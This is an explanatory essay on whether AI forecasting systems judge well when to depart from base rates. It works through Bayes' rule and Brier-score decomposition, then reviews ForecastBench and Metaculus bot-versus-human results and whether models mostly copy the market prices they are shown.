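# Do language model forecasters know when to depart from base rates?

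## Base rates, exceptions and how forecasts are scored

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a question that will later have a definite answer, such as whether a ceasefire will last until June or whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March. Intelligence analysts, investors and insurers have long made such forecasts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make them too, and on several live tests they are about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

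Good forecasters tend to start by working out how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. That frequency is the base rate, and the set of past cases is the reference class. If 5 of the last 100 comparable border disputes turned into wars, the base rate is 5%, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about the next dispute should say 5%. Usually the forecaster knows something else, such as that one side has moved its army up to the border. The forecaster then has to decide whether this dispute differs from the other hundred, and by how much. The difference between the final forecast and the base rate is the departure.

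Researchers disagree about how well language models judge when, and how far, to depart from base rates. Some think the models do it well, some think they stay too close to their starting number, and others think they see exceptions that don't exist. To settle this, researchers need a standard for how large a departure should be and a way of scoring forecasts that penalises mistaken departures. Both existed long before language models, as did evidence that people find the task hard.

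### Choosing the reference class

The quality of a base rate depends on which cases the forecaster chooses to count. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of an insurer who wants to know the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within twelve months. The insurer would like to count past customers exactly like Alice, but there are none. Each feature the insurer drops from the description, such as her weight or an old illness, brings more people into the class but makes them less like her. A very narrow class gives an unreliable estimate because it holds so few cases, while a very broad one gives a reliable estimate that may have little to do with Alice.

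Several classes can also fit the same case and give different answers. Roth and Tolbert retell a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Ten of the spectators are Boy Scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three are Canadians, and 2 of those paid. Alfred is at the rodeo, and he is both a Scout and a Canadian. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if one counts all spectators, 10% if one counts Scouts and 33% if one counts Canadians. Nobody can look up the rate for Canadian Scouts, because Alfred is the only one. (Taken strictly, the counts clear him. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one payer must be both. Forecasters are rarely so lucky, though it does show that combining classes can reveal more than picking one.)

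Statistics alone cannot determine which reference class is right for a single case. Roth and Tolbert argue that this problem shrinks once someone makes many forecasts and checks them. If two models fit the past data equally well but disagree about a sizeable share of cases, the cases where one model gives clearly higher probabilities than the other form their own reference class. Counting the outcomes in that class will show that at least one model's probabilities are off.

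A single forecast of 24% proves very little if the event doesn't happen. To judge departures from base rates, an evaluator can collect every question on which a forecaster went well above the base rate and count how many of those events occurred. This requires many resolved questions of a similar sort, which are hard to find in some subjects, including AI progress.

### How far evidence should move a forecast

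Given a base rate, Bayes' rule fixes the size of the departure. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event will not happen. A ratio of 1 means the evidence gives no reason to change the forecast, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against the event.

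If 50 of 1,000 border-dispute questions resolve Yes and 950 resolve No, the base rate gives odds of 1 to 19. If a warning sign, such as an army moving up to the border, appears in 60% of the Yes cases and 10% of the No cases, its likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives 6 to 19, so the probability of Yes when the sign appears is 6/25, or 24%.

Counting gives the same result. The sign appears in 30 of the 50 Yes cases and 95 of the 950 No cases, so it appears in 125 cases, of which 30, or 24%, are Yes. The forecaster needs this 24%, the share of signs that were followed by war. An answer near 60% would mistakenly use the share of wars that were preceded by the sign. Medical testers call the 60% the test's sensitivity and the 24% its positive predictive value, as Vrieze explains in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*.

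The absence of the sign is also evidence, and it lowers the probability of Yes from 5% to 2.3%. The sign is missing in 40% of Yes cases and 90% of No cases, a likelihood ratio of about 0.44.

Departures from a base rate are best measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio then becomes addition. A likelihood ratio of 6 adds about 1.8 to the log-odds whatever the base rate was. In percentage points, the same evidence produces very different changes, lifting 1% to just under 6%, 5% to 24% and 50% to 86%. A forecaster who moves from 1% to 6% may therefore look timid next to one who moves from 50% to 86%, although both gave the evidence the same weight.

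A forecaster with several pieces of evidence can multiply their likelihood ratios only if each piece adds new information. If two newspapers print the same agency report about troop movements, that is one piece of evidence. A forecaster who counts it twice multiplies the odds by 36 instead of 6, and arrives at 65% instead of 24%.

### Missed breaks and false exceptions

A forecaster can miss a break by staying at the base rate when the case really is different, or make a false exception by leaving the base rate when it is not. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, illustrate both errors from business history. In the late 1970s the American bicycle maker Schwinn took the mountain bike for a fad, was slow to build one, and lost its lead in the market as a result. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving towards an X-ray manufacturing method, concluded that the whole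 technology was about to change, and shifted significant resources to follow them, but the change never came. Massey and Wu add that such stories need careful handling, and rightly, since breaks are easy to spot afterwards.

Both companies were trying to detect a regime change, a lasting change in the process that produces outcomes, after which the old base rate no longer holds. Other exceptions concern only one case. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula fitted to a man's past habits predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because people with freshly broken legs hardly ever go to the cinema. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to zero and outweighs any base rate.

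Few reasons for overriding a base rate are as good as the broken leg in Meehl's example, and it is hard in practice to tell the good reasons from the rest. Meehl's book compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, and the rules did well. In his 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reported that there were by then 136 such studies, at most 5% of which favoured the clinician.

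That does not yet answer the broken-leg question, because an expert who sees the formula's output and may depart from it should do at least as well as the formula. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, reports that experts who are allowed to override a formula find too many exceptions and make more mistaken corrections than sound ones.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who see an algorithm's recommendation and may overrule it. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to the working-paper version. So some people can spot real exceptions, but a person's confidence that they have found one is poor evidence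 that they have.

It is less clear how far this applies to wars, markets and technology. Meehl noted that nearly all of his early studies predicted success in training or schooling, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis. In such settings, similar cases recur under much the same conditions, so a formula ought to work best there. Where the underlying process can change, sticking to the formula carries a risk that could hardly show up in those studies.

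Massey and Wu built experiments around that risk. A computer drew coloured balls from a mostly red urn. Before each draw it might switch permanently to a mostly blue one, and subjects had to judge whether it had. The screen showed them everything they needed to apply Bayes' rule: the chance of a switch on each draw, which ran from 2% to 20% in the first study, and the mix of balls in each urn, which ranged from a noisy pair (60% red against 40% red) to a precise one (90% against 10%).

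The correct response depends heavily on the setting. With a 2% chance of a switch and noisy urns, a blue first ball raises the odds of a switch from 2:98 to 3:98, a probability of about 3%. With a 20% chance of a switch and precise urns, the same ball raises the probability to 69%. Massey and Wu predicted that people would react mainly to the ball and too little to the setting, which they call system neglect. People would then underreact to signs of change where change is common and signals are clear, and overreact where change is rare and signals are noisy.

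That claim is about relative reactions. In the first study, the 40 subjects revised their estimates too little in 11 of the 12 settings, but by differing amounts. Where change was most likely and the urns most distinct, their typical revision after a blue ball was 11.6 percentage points, when Bayes' rule called for 23.1. The shortfall was much smaller in the most stable and noisy setting, where they revised by 2.2 points when the rule called for 5.6. A second study arranged the draws so that the correct answer was nearly the same in every setting, which rules out the explanation that people merely report probabilities with random error. The pattern remained, with people ending up too low in the unstable, precise settings and too high in the stable, noisy ones.

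In the third study, 50 students bet on the colour of the next ball. They should have switched to blue once the probability that the balls were coming from the blue urn passed 50%. On average, they waited until that probability was 90% in the most unstable and precise setting, but switched at 11% in the most stable and noisy one. Overall, they changed their bets 42% more often than they would have by following Bayes' rule.

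People changed their answers too little when they had to state a probability and too readily when they had to choose a colour. Massey and Wu suggest that the subjects who stated probabilities started from their previous answer, using it as an anchor, and adjusted it too slowly. A bet on red or blue doesn't allow small adjustments. If they are right, whether someone seems to underreact or overreact depends partly on how the question is asked. This may also matter for language models, which researchers have since tested in similar ways.

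### The Brier score

The Brier score is the usual way to compare how wrong forecasters' probabilities were. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

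Suppose an event has true probability *p* and the forecaster says *f*. With probability *p* the event happens and the penalty is (1 − *f*)². With probability 1 − *p* it does not, and the penalty is *f*². The expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p* − 2*pf* + *f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures the unpredictability of the event itself, which no forecaster can reduce. The term (*f* − *p*)² is the penalty for missing the true probability. It is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so the best strategy for scoring well is to report an honest best estimate.

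Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, derives the same formula and draws some practical warnings from it. Even a perfect forecaster scores above zero, averaging 0.09 on events with a true probability of 10% and 0.16 on events with a true probability of 20%. That difference of 0.07 comes entirely from the questions, whereas being wrong by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the average score. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, and a low score may only mean that the questions were easy.

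Chance also affects scores. Hoessly simulated forecasts for events whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over 300 events, a perfect forecaster typically scored 0.167, with 95% of scores between 0.144 and 0.190. A forecaster with random errors of up to 20 percentage points typically scored 0.179, with 95% of scores between 0.156 and 0.203. The two ranges mostly overlap. It is better to compare forecasters on the same questions because this removes much of the noise.

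The Brier score also penalizes errors near zero fairly lightly. Forecasting 11% when the true probability is 1% worsens the expected score by exactly as much as forecasting 55% when the true probability is 45%, even though the first forecast's odds are off by a factor of about twelve and the second's by only one and a half.

### What an overstated signal costs

The 1,000 questions described earlier have a base rate of 5%, and the right forecast when the warning sign is present is 24%. The table gives the Brier scores of forecasters who interpret the sign differently. Half and twice the right departure are measured in log-odds from the base rate.

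| Forecaster | Forecast with the sign | Forecast without it | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the base rate | 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| Makes half the right departure | 11% | 3.4% | 0.0444 |
| Makes the right departure | 24% | 2.3% | 0.0423 |
| Makes twice the right departure | 65% | 1.0% | 0.0640 |
| Says 80% whenever the sign appears | 80% | 2.3% | 0.0815 |

Using the sign correctly improves the score only slightly, from 0.0475 to about 0.042, because most of the remaining error comes from unpredictability that no sign removes. Forecasting 80% for flagged disputes worsens the score to about 0.082. The forecaster is right that flagged disputes are more dangerous, but overstating the sign scores far worse than ignoring it. In Bayes' terms, a forecast of 80% treats the sign as if its likelihood ratio were 76.

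With the unflagged forecasts left at 2.3%, a forecaster can give any probability from about 4% to about 44% on the flagged questions and still beat the flat base rate. But moving too far does more harm than moving too little. A forecaster who moves half as far as they should, measured in log odds, keeps about 60% of the available gain. One who moves twice as far as they should, perhaps by counting one news report as two, does considerably worse than the flat base rate. This asymmetry is specific to rare events. At a base rate of 50%, the same sign should raise the forecast to 86%. Moving half as far misses that by 15 percentage points, and moving twice as far misses it by only 12.

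A good average score doesn't show that caution is always best, because averaging can hide rare, large errors. Suppose that 5 questions in 1,000 are true breaks from the base rate, each with a 90% chance of Yes, and a forecaster stays at 5% on all of them. Its expected Brier score on each of those questions is 0.72 higher (worse) than if it had forecast 90%, but its average over all 1,000 rises by less than 0.004. The forecaster could therefore miss every true break and still have a respectable Brier score.

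### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in five of the events given a 20% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If 50 of 1,000 events happen, a forecaster who gives each one a 5% probability is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) points out that the constant base rate is the only forecast with both properties. It is a decent benchmark, but it gives every event the same probability, so nobody could use it to decide which ones to watch.

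The Brier score contains both qualities, and Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, sets out how to separate them:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score that the constant base rate would get, which is 0.0475 for the thousand questions. The forecaster who gives 24% and 2.3% has no miscalibration, and discrimination lowers their score by 0.0052. The forecaster who gives 80% instead of 24% gets the same reduction for sorting the questions into the same two groups, but miscalibration adds 0.0392 to their score. A formula fitted on past forecasts could correct this afterwards by turning each 80% into 24%. This correction, called recalibration, could not help a forecaster who never noticed the sign.

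Some measures of discrimination mix the two qualities. A common one takes the average forecast for events that happened and subtracts the average for those that did not. For the thousand questions, that gap is 0.11 with forecasts of 24% and 0.39 with forecasts of 80%. The overstated forecasts score more than three times as high, although both sets of forecasts rely on the same sign.

Calibration alone can be just as misleading. Resin re-examined a recalibration method that groups similar forecasts into bins and replaces each forecast with the frequency observed in its bin. Across seven image classifiers, on a test with 100 kinds of object, the method cut miscalibration by more than 90% but also erased most of the differences between forecasts. The Brier score more than doubled, and the share of images labelled correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. A smoother method that keeps the forecasts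 in their original order reduced miscalibration only slightly but left discrimination intact. It had the best Brier score of all the methods Resin tried.

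## The case that AI forecasters already judge exceptions well

In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether Anthropic, an American AI company, would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May, and it was. There were few comparable cases, so forecasters had to rely mostly on the particulars. On questions like this, forecasters lose points if they stick to the base rate when the case is an exception, or depart from it when the case is not. The best human forecasters answer such questions well. If AI systems now do equally well on them, they must be judging exceptions about as well as those people do, because otherwise their mistakes would lower their scores.

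The writer Scott Alexander has made some of the boldest claims for these systems. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), he describes a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Traders make money there only by disagreeing with the market price in the right direction, so profits like that would be very direct evidence of good judgment. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it, and nobody knows how many there are. Tournaments give better evidence because the organisers record every forecast, including the bad ones.

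In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) offers an explanation of how a language model could judge exceptions well without any experience of living in the world. A year earlier, he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he has changed his mind. He now thinks that human forecasters often use judgment in place of analysis they don't have time to do. A model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, an AI system from Preseen, a forecasting company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. A forecaster who checks that many facts is more likely to discover that the man in Meehl's example has broken his leg. De Neufville adds that these systems still sometimes misapply probability,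 rely too much on their own reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

### ForecastBench and its two kinds of question

Much of the evidence comes from *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026. The institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares language models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.

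*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the test, which gives entrants 500 yes-or-no questions about the future every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling templates with figures from public data series. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a coming 30-day period than its recent average, and another whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties over about four months, and another whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

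Dataset questions suit computers because much of the work is looking up figures and calculating base rates. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways, because they often require judgment about novel, one-off events. Market questions are therefore the more relevant half for testing how well AI forecasters judge exceptions.

Entrants answer different questions in different months, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. ForecastBench corrects for this by estimating how hard each question was. For dataset questions, it uses a statistical model to estimate difficulty from everyone's results. For market questions, it uses the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due, as the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) explains in *The Copier Line*, based on the benchmark's published code. The adjusted score on a market question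 is the forecaster's squared error minus the market's. If the market stood at 70%, the forecaster said 80% and the event happened, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09, or −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the market. Forecasters see a slightly older market price before they answer, so a good score doesn't prove that they worked out the answer independently.

### The July 2026 result

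In October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected models to match the superforecasters around November 2026.

By July, earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the best systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system, which ranked highest, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyzes their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

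The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

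On market questions, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the median superforecaster forecast, which no AI system had done before. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions was roughly 0.039 and the nearest AI system's was 0.059. By August, in Dominus's recalculation, the superforecasters had an adjusted score of −0.017 and Cassi had −0.022. The best AI system had gone from 0.020 behind to 0.005 ahead, but that lead is small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% intervals run from −0.040 to −0.006 for Cassi and from −0.035 to −0.002 for the superforecasters.

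The AI systems look even stronger on dataset questions. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that counts only those questions. Early rankings there can drop, as they did for three of the four DeepMind models that were above the superforecasters in March but had fallen back by mid-April. The 17 results are also not independent, since one company, Torchcast, made the top three submissions. Still, it would be hard to attribute all 17 to luck.

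The market questions may be less novel than the institute suggests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points to two of the institute's examples, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports statistics and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer both. A system could therefore earn a good score on market questions partly by handling base rates well.

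### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of the ten best AI entrants ("bots") forecast the same questions in the same season. Metaculus chooses the Pros for their excellent records on its platform. It chooses the bots by ranking them on questions that the Pros don't answer, which keeps it from picking bots that merely got lucky on the questions used for the comparison. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

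If the event happens, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

If the event does not happen, the formula uses the two teams' probabilities of No. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages for all six comparisons so far. The last column of the table shows what each average would mean for a single event that happened after the Pros gave it an 80% chance.

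| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent bot forecast when the Pros say 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The Pros won three of the first four seasons by a statistically significant margin, and their lead seemed to be growing, perhaps partly because the questions changed. Metaculus notes that the 2024 seasons used only yes-or-no questions, while the 2025 seasons added numeric and multiple-choice ones, on which the Pros' lead tended to be larger.

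By spring 2026 the gap between the bots and the Pros had almost closed. The summer gap had a p-value of 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). The bots gained most on the Pros between mid-2025 and early 2026, and there is no good evidence that they have gained since.

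The best individual forecasters were still people. In spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Bots do better in teams, up to a point. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots lowers the score, and in summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

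In the spring results, the bot team was ahead on numeric questions (+3.47) but behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from these differences, because there were only 63 yes-or-no questions and far fewer of the other types.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to both people and bots. Preseen's bot came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, fourth and fifth. De Neufville, despite his connection with Preseen, regards such placings as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests.

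### Calibration and discrimination

Scores like these combine calibration with discrimination, and discrimination matters more for exceptions.

In the first Metaculus comparison, in the third quarter of 2024, the bot team was worse than the Pros at both calibration and discrimination. The bots' probabilities were also less consistent with each other. Where two forecasts should have added up to a third, Metaculus reported that the Pros' sum was 2% too high on average and the bots' was 24% too high. One season later, the top bot and the Pros were both well calibrated, according to Metaculus, but the Pros were better at discrimination.

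This history supports the optimistic view. If the best bot was already well calibrated at the end of 2024 and still lost, better calibration alone is unlikely to explain how bots caught up. They probably became better at telling cases apart. Some of that improvement may have come from finding more facts, but finding the relevant fact is a large part of recognising an exception.

Without access to the news, models are only modestly able to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, giving them only the wording of each question and no ability to search. On questions that resolved after nearly all the models' training data ended, four of Anthropic's Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always giving the base rate would have scored about 0.216.

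The researchers split Claude Opus's score of 0.193 on these later questions into uncertainty (0.215), minus discrimination (0.034), plus miscalibration (0.012). Perfect recalibration would have improved the score only to 0.181, and any further improvement would have required better discrimination between the questions. Nobody could have predicted all of those outcomes, but a model that could read the news would surely have done better.

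Li and colleagues also found that the Claude models tended to be wrong about the same events. The correlation between the models' squared errors averaged 0.53 on older questions and 0.75 on the later ones. Combining similar models may therefore do little to catch an exception that one of them misses.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main objection, that ForecastBench's human forecasts are out of date, is sound. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered the benchmark's questions on 21 July 2024, and nobody has tested them on it since. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. The AI systems now compared with them answered different questions, up to two years later. The comparison therefore depends on the difficulty adjustment, which the Forecasting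 Research Institute acknowledges becomes less reliable over time.

Month-to-month changes in the published scores can also be misleading. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has used the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which perfect forecasts score 100 and constant forecasts of 50% score 50. Between April and August the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the scale, which shifts as the pool of questions becomes harder.

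Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and didn't work in teams. About eight people answered each question, whereas even a basic job for one of its clients uses at least 16, who can update their forecasts as news comes in. AI developers have also had two years to study the types of dataset question. All this suggests that ForecastBench underestimates superforecasters at their best, but not that the AI systems forecast badly.

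The Metaculus comparison avoids most of these problems. The Pros and the bots forecast the same questions. The Pros have three days for each question and can see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots get the last hour and a half and can't see what the Pros said. In July 2026 Good Judgment cited Metaculus in support of its own position, because the Pros had won every published comparison by a large margin. Less than two months later, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results. Good Judgment's remaining complaint is that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, and the spring questions did all resolve within about five months.

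The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline. As of early December, it does not seem to have released any results. Good Judgment expects the new round to repeat the old faults unless the superforecasters can work together and update their forecasts.

Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat top humans at ordinary questions about whether something will happen, but that it is unclear how far this success extends to other kinds of question. One other kind is the conditional question, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won the next election. About a year earlier, the institute tested models on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse on them. This matters here because answering a conditional question means working out what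 would follow from a change that hasn't happened yet.

Another common worry is that backtests leak the answers to the models. In a backtest, researchers ask a model about past events and try to withhold later information. The outcome can still get in through the model's training data, or through a search that returns an article written or updated after the supposed date of the forecast. A forecast that only reproduces the known outcome will then seem to show excellent judgment. Telling the model to ignore later information doesn't solve the problem, according to earlier work that Li and colleagues cite.

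Their own results show some sign of such memory. On questions that resolved before the end of 2024, the Claude models did at least as well on the most heavily traded markets as on the least traded ones, but on later questions they did worse on the heavily traded markets. Partial memory of famous events would produce this pattern. But the effect was modest, and overall the models did no better on the older questions than on the later ones.

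Leakage does not affect the main results from ForecastBench or Metaculus, because both use only questions about events that have not yet happened. The case for parity can rely entirely on those live tests.

### Rare breaks in an average score

Even a completely fair comparison would show only that AI systems and top human forecasters have about the same total error. On most questions, nothing unusual happens. Dominus found that on half of ForecastBench's market questions, the market price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders considered the answer nearly settled. At Metaculus, 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 resolved No. With so many questions like these, missing a few exceptions barely affects the average error.

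The Metaculus score penalizes a missed break more severely than the Brier score does, so missed breaks are more likely to show in the average. In the earlier example of a true break with a 90% chance of Yes, suppose the Pros say 90% and the bots stay at 5%. The bots lose 289 points if the event happens and gain 225 if it doesn't, for an expected loss of about 238. If one question in twenty were like this and the bots missed them all, they would trail by about 12 points on average. The 95% interval for their spring score ran only from −4.87 to 2.37, which makes that very unlikely unless the bots had a large advantage on the other questions.

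Rarer breaks would be much harder to detect. If there were 5 in every 1,000 questions, missing all of them would lower the bots' scores by only 1.2 points on average, about the size of the spring gap. At that rate, a season of 99 questions would have a 61% chance of containing no breaks.

ForecastBench has a similar problem. One such miss has an expected Brier penalty of 0.72, which adds 0.013 to the average score over the 57 resolved market questions that the superforecasters answered. That is more than twice Cassi's lead, so a single question could reverse the ranking.

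Comparisons with humans also don't reveal exceptions that both sides miss. If the Pros and the bots both give 5% to an event that then happens, the gap between their scores doesn't change. Matching the best human forecasters would therefore show good judgment about exceptions only if those forecasters have it.

The pattern of wins in spring is also ambiguous. The Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Bots that were good at identifying exceptions could produce this pattern by losing slightly on ordinary questions and winning by a lot when something unusual happened. Bots that were merely cautious could also produce it. If the Pros forecast 97% and the bots forecast 90%, the bots score about 7 points worse than the Pros when the event happens and 120 points better when it doesn't, even if they identified nothing unusual about the case.

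Bots can even win by a large margin after poor research. Metaculus describes a question from an earlier season about how well AI bots would place in one of its quarterly cups. The Pros gave the outcome 0.7%, the bots gave it 81%, and it happened. The Pros had looked up two bots' current positions, 277th and 299th, and relied on them too heavily. The bots had failed to find their current position and were simply optimistic about AI progress. Under the head-to-head formula, those two forecasts would give the bots about 475 points, enough to raise their average over a 99-question season by almost five points.

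## The case that they stay too close to the number they are given

A system can also match good forecasters by copying them. On ForecastBench's market questions, every entrant sees a recent market price before answering. A system that submits that price unchanged will score well whenever the traders judged the case well, even if it could not have done so itself. Good Judgment complains that nobody has checked whether the top systems do much more than copy the price.

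A market price is a very different anchor from a base rate. Just before the US Federal Reserve announced its interest rate decision on 29 July 2026, markets put the chance of an increase at roughly one in three, according to Axios (2026), although it would have been the first in recent memory that the Fed had not signalled beforehand. A base rate from recent meetings would have been close to zero. The price was much higher because traders had already taken in the news about this meeting.

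If traders have seen an army move up to a border, the price of a bet on war already reflects it. A forecaster who gives war a higher probability than the price implies because of the same army counts that evidence twice. To improve on the price, a forecaster must know something the traders don't, or see that they have misjudged what they know. Knowing when to depart from a market price is therefore a harder test than knowing when to depart from a base rate.

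A model that copies the number it is given can therefore also depart from the base rate by the right amount without any judgment of its own. Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions*, reports on a study in which the outcome that Kalshi's traders favoured before each Fed meeting was right every time, including the surprise half-point cut of September 2024. A forecaster who copied Kalshi would have predicted that cut, which one relying on the base rate would probably have missed because the Fed usually moves in quarter points.

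### What a copier would score

Dominus calculated in August 2026 what an entrant would score on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the market price it sees. That price is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Over 3,175 resolved questions, it was slightly less accurate than the price on the due date, with a Brier score of 0.0843 compared with 0.0767. Copying the older price would earn 70.93 points on the Brier Index, where higher is better, so any entrant that scored lower would have done better by submitting the price it was given.

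Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 were at or below the line.

ForecastBench's organisers also run their own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. Without the price, these models scored 51.5, barely more than the 50 points they would get by answering 50% every time. With it, they scored 68.1. The price helped in 29 of 30 runs, and nearly all the baseline models' skill came from the traders who set it. Other entrants may use search tools that the baseline models lack, so a full system would probably do better than they did when no price is given.

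The score of 68.1 counts against the view that models stay too close to the price. A model that never moved from the price would have scored 70.93, so these models must have moved, and on balance the moves made their forecasts worse. The shortfall is about 0.017 in Brier score, which is what a forecaster would lose by shifting every price 13 percentage points in directions unrelated to the price's errors.

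*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the paper that introduced ForecastBench, found that models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo did only about as well as the median forecast in a survey of people with little or no forecasting experience, even when the models could see a human crowd's forecast on market questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts later had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, where exact copying would give 1, a figure that Good Judgment has publicised. Some of the models' early progress on market questions may have consisted of learning not to change a good forecast.

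### Testing 527 entries at once

An entry can score better or worse than the market by luck, so Dominus tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions, redrawing each entry's questions at random 2,000 times to see how much its average score varied. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

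The correction is necessary because some entries in a large field will beat the market by luck. If all 527 entries were only as accurate as the market, about 13 would still pass an ordinary test for being better, since 2.5% of such entries pass by chance. Most entries clearly lose to the market, so fewer could pass by luck. Dominus counted 90 whose true advantage could be zero. About two of those should pass by chance alone, and two did: Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

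Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which aims to keep flukes to no more than 5% of the declared winners. The threshold gets stricter as the number of entries grows. With 527 tests, a single winner needs a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. If two entries stand out, both must be below about 0.0002, and so on. Neither Cassi's p-value of 0.004 nor the superforecasters' 0.017 came close.

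No entry could have passed on its own, however good it was, because with 2,000 redraws the test can't produce a p-value below 0.0005, which is five times the cutoff for a lone winner. The lack of winners is therefore weak evidence that no system can beat the market.

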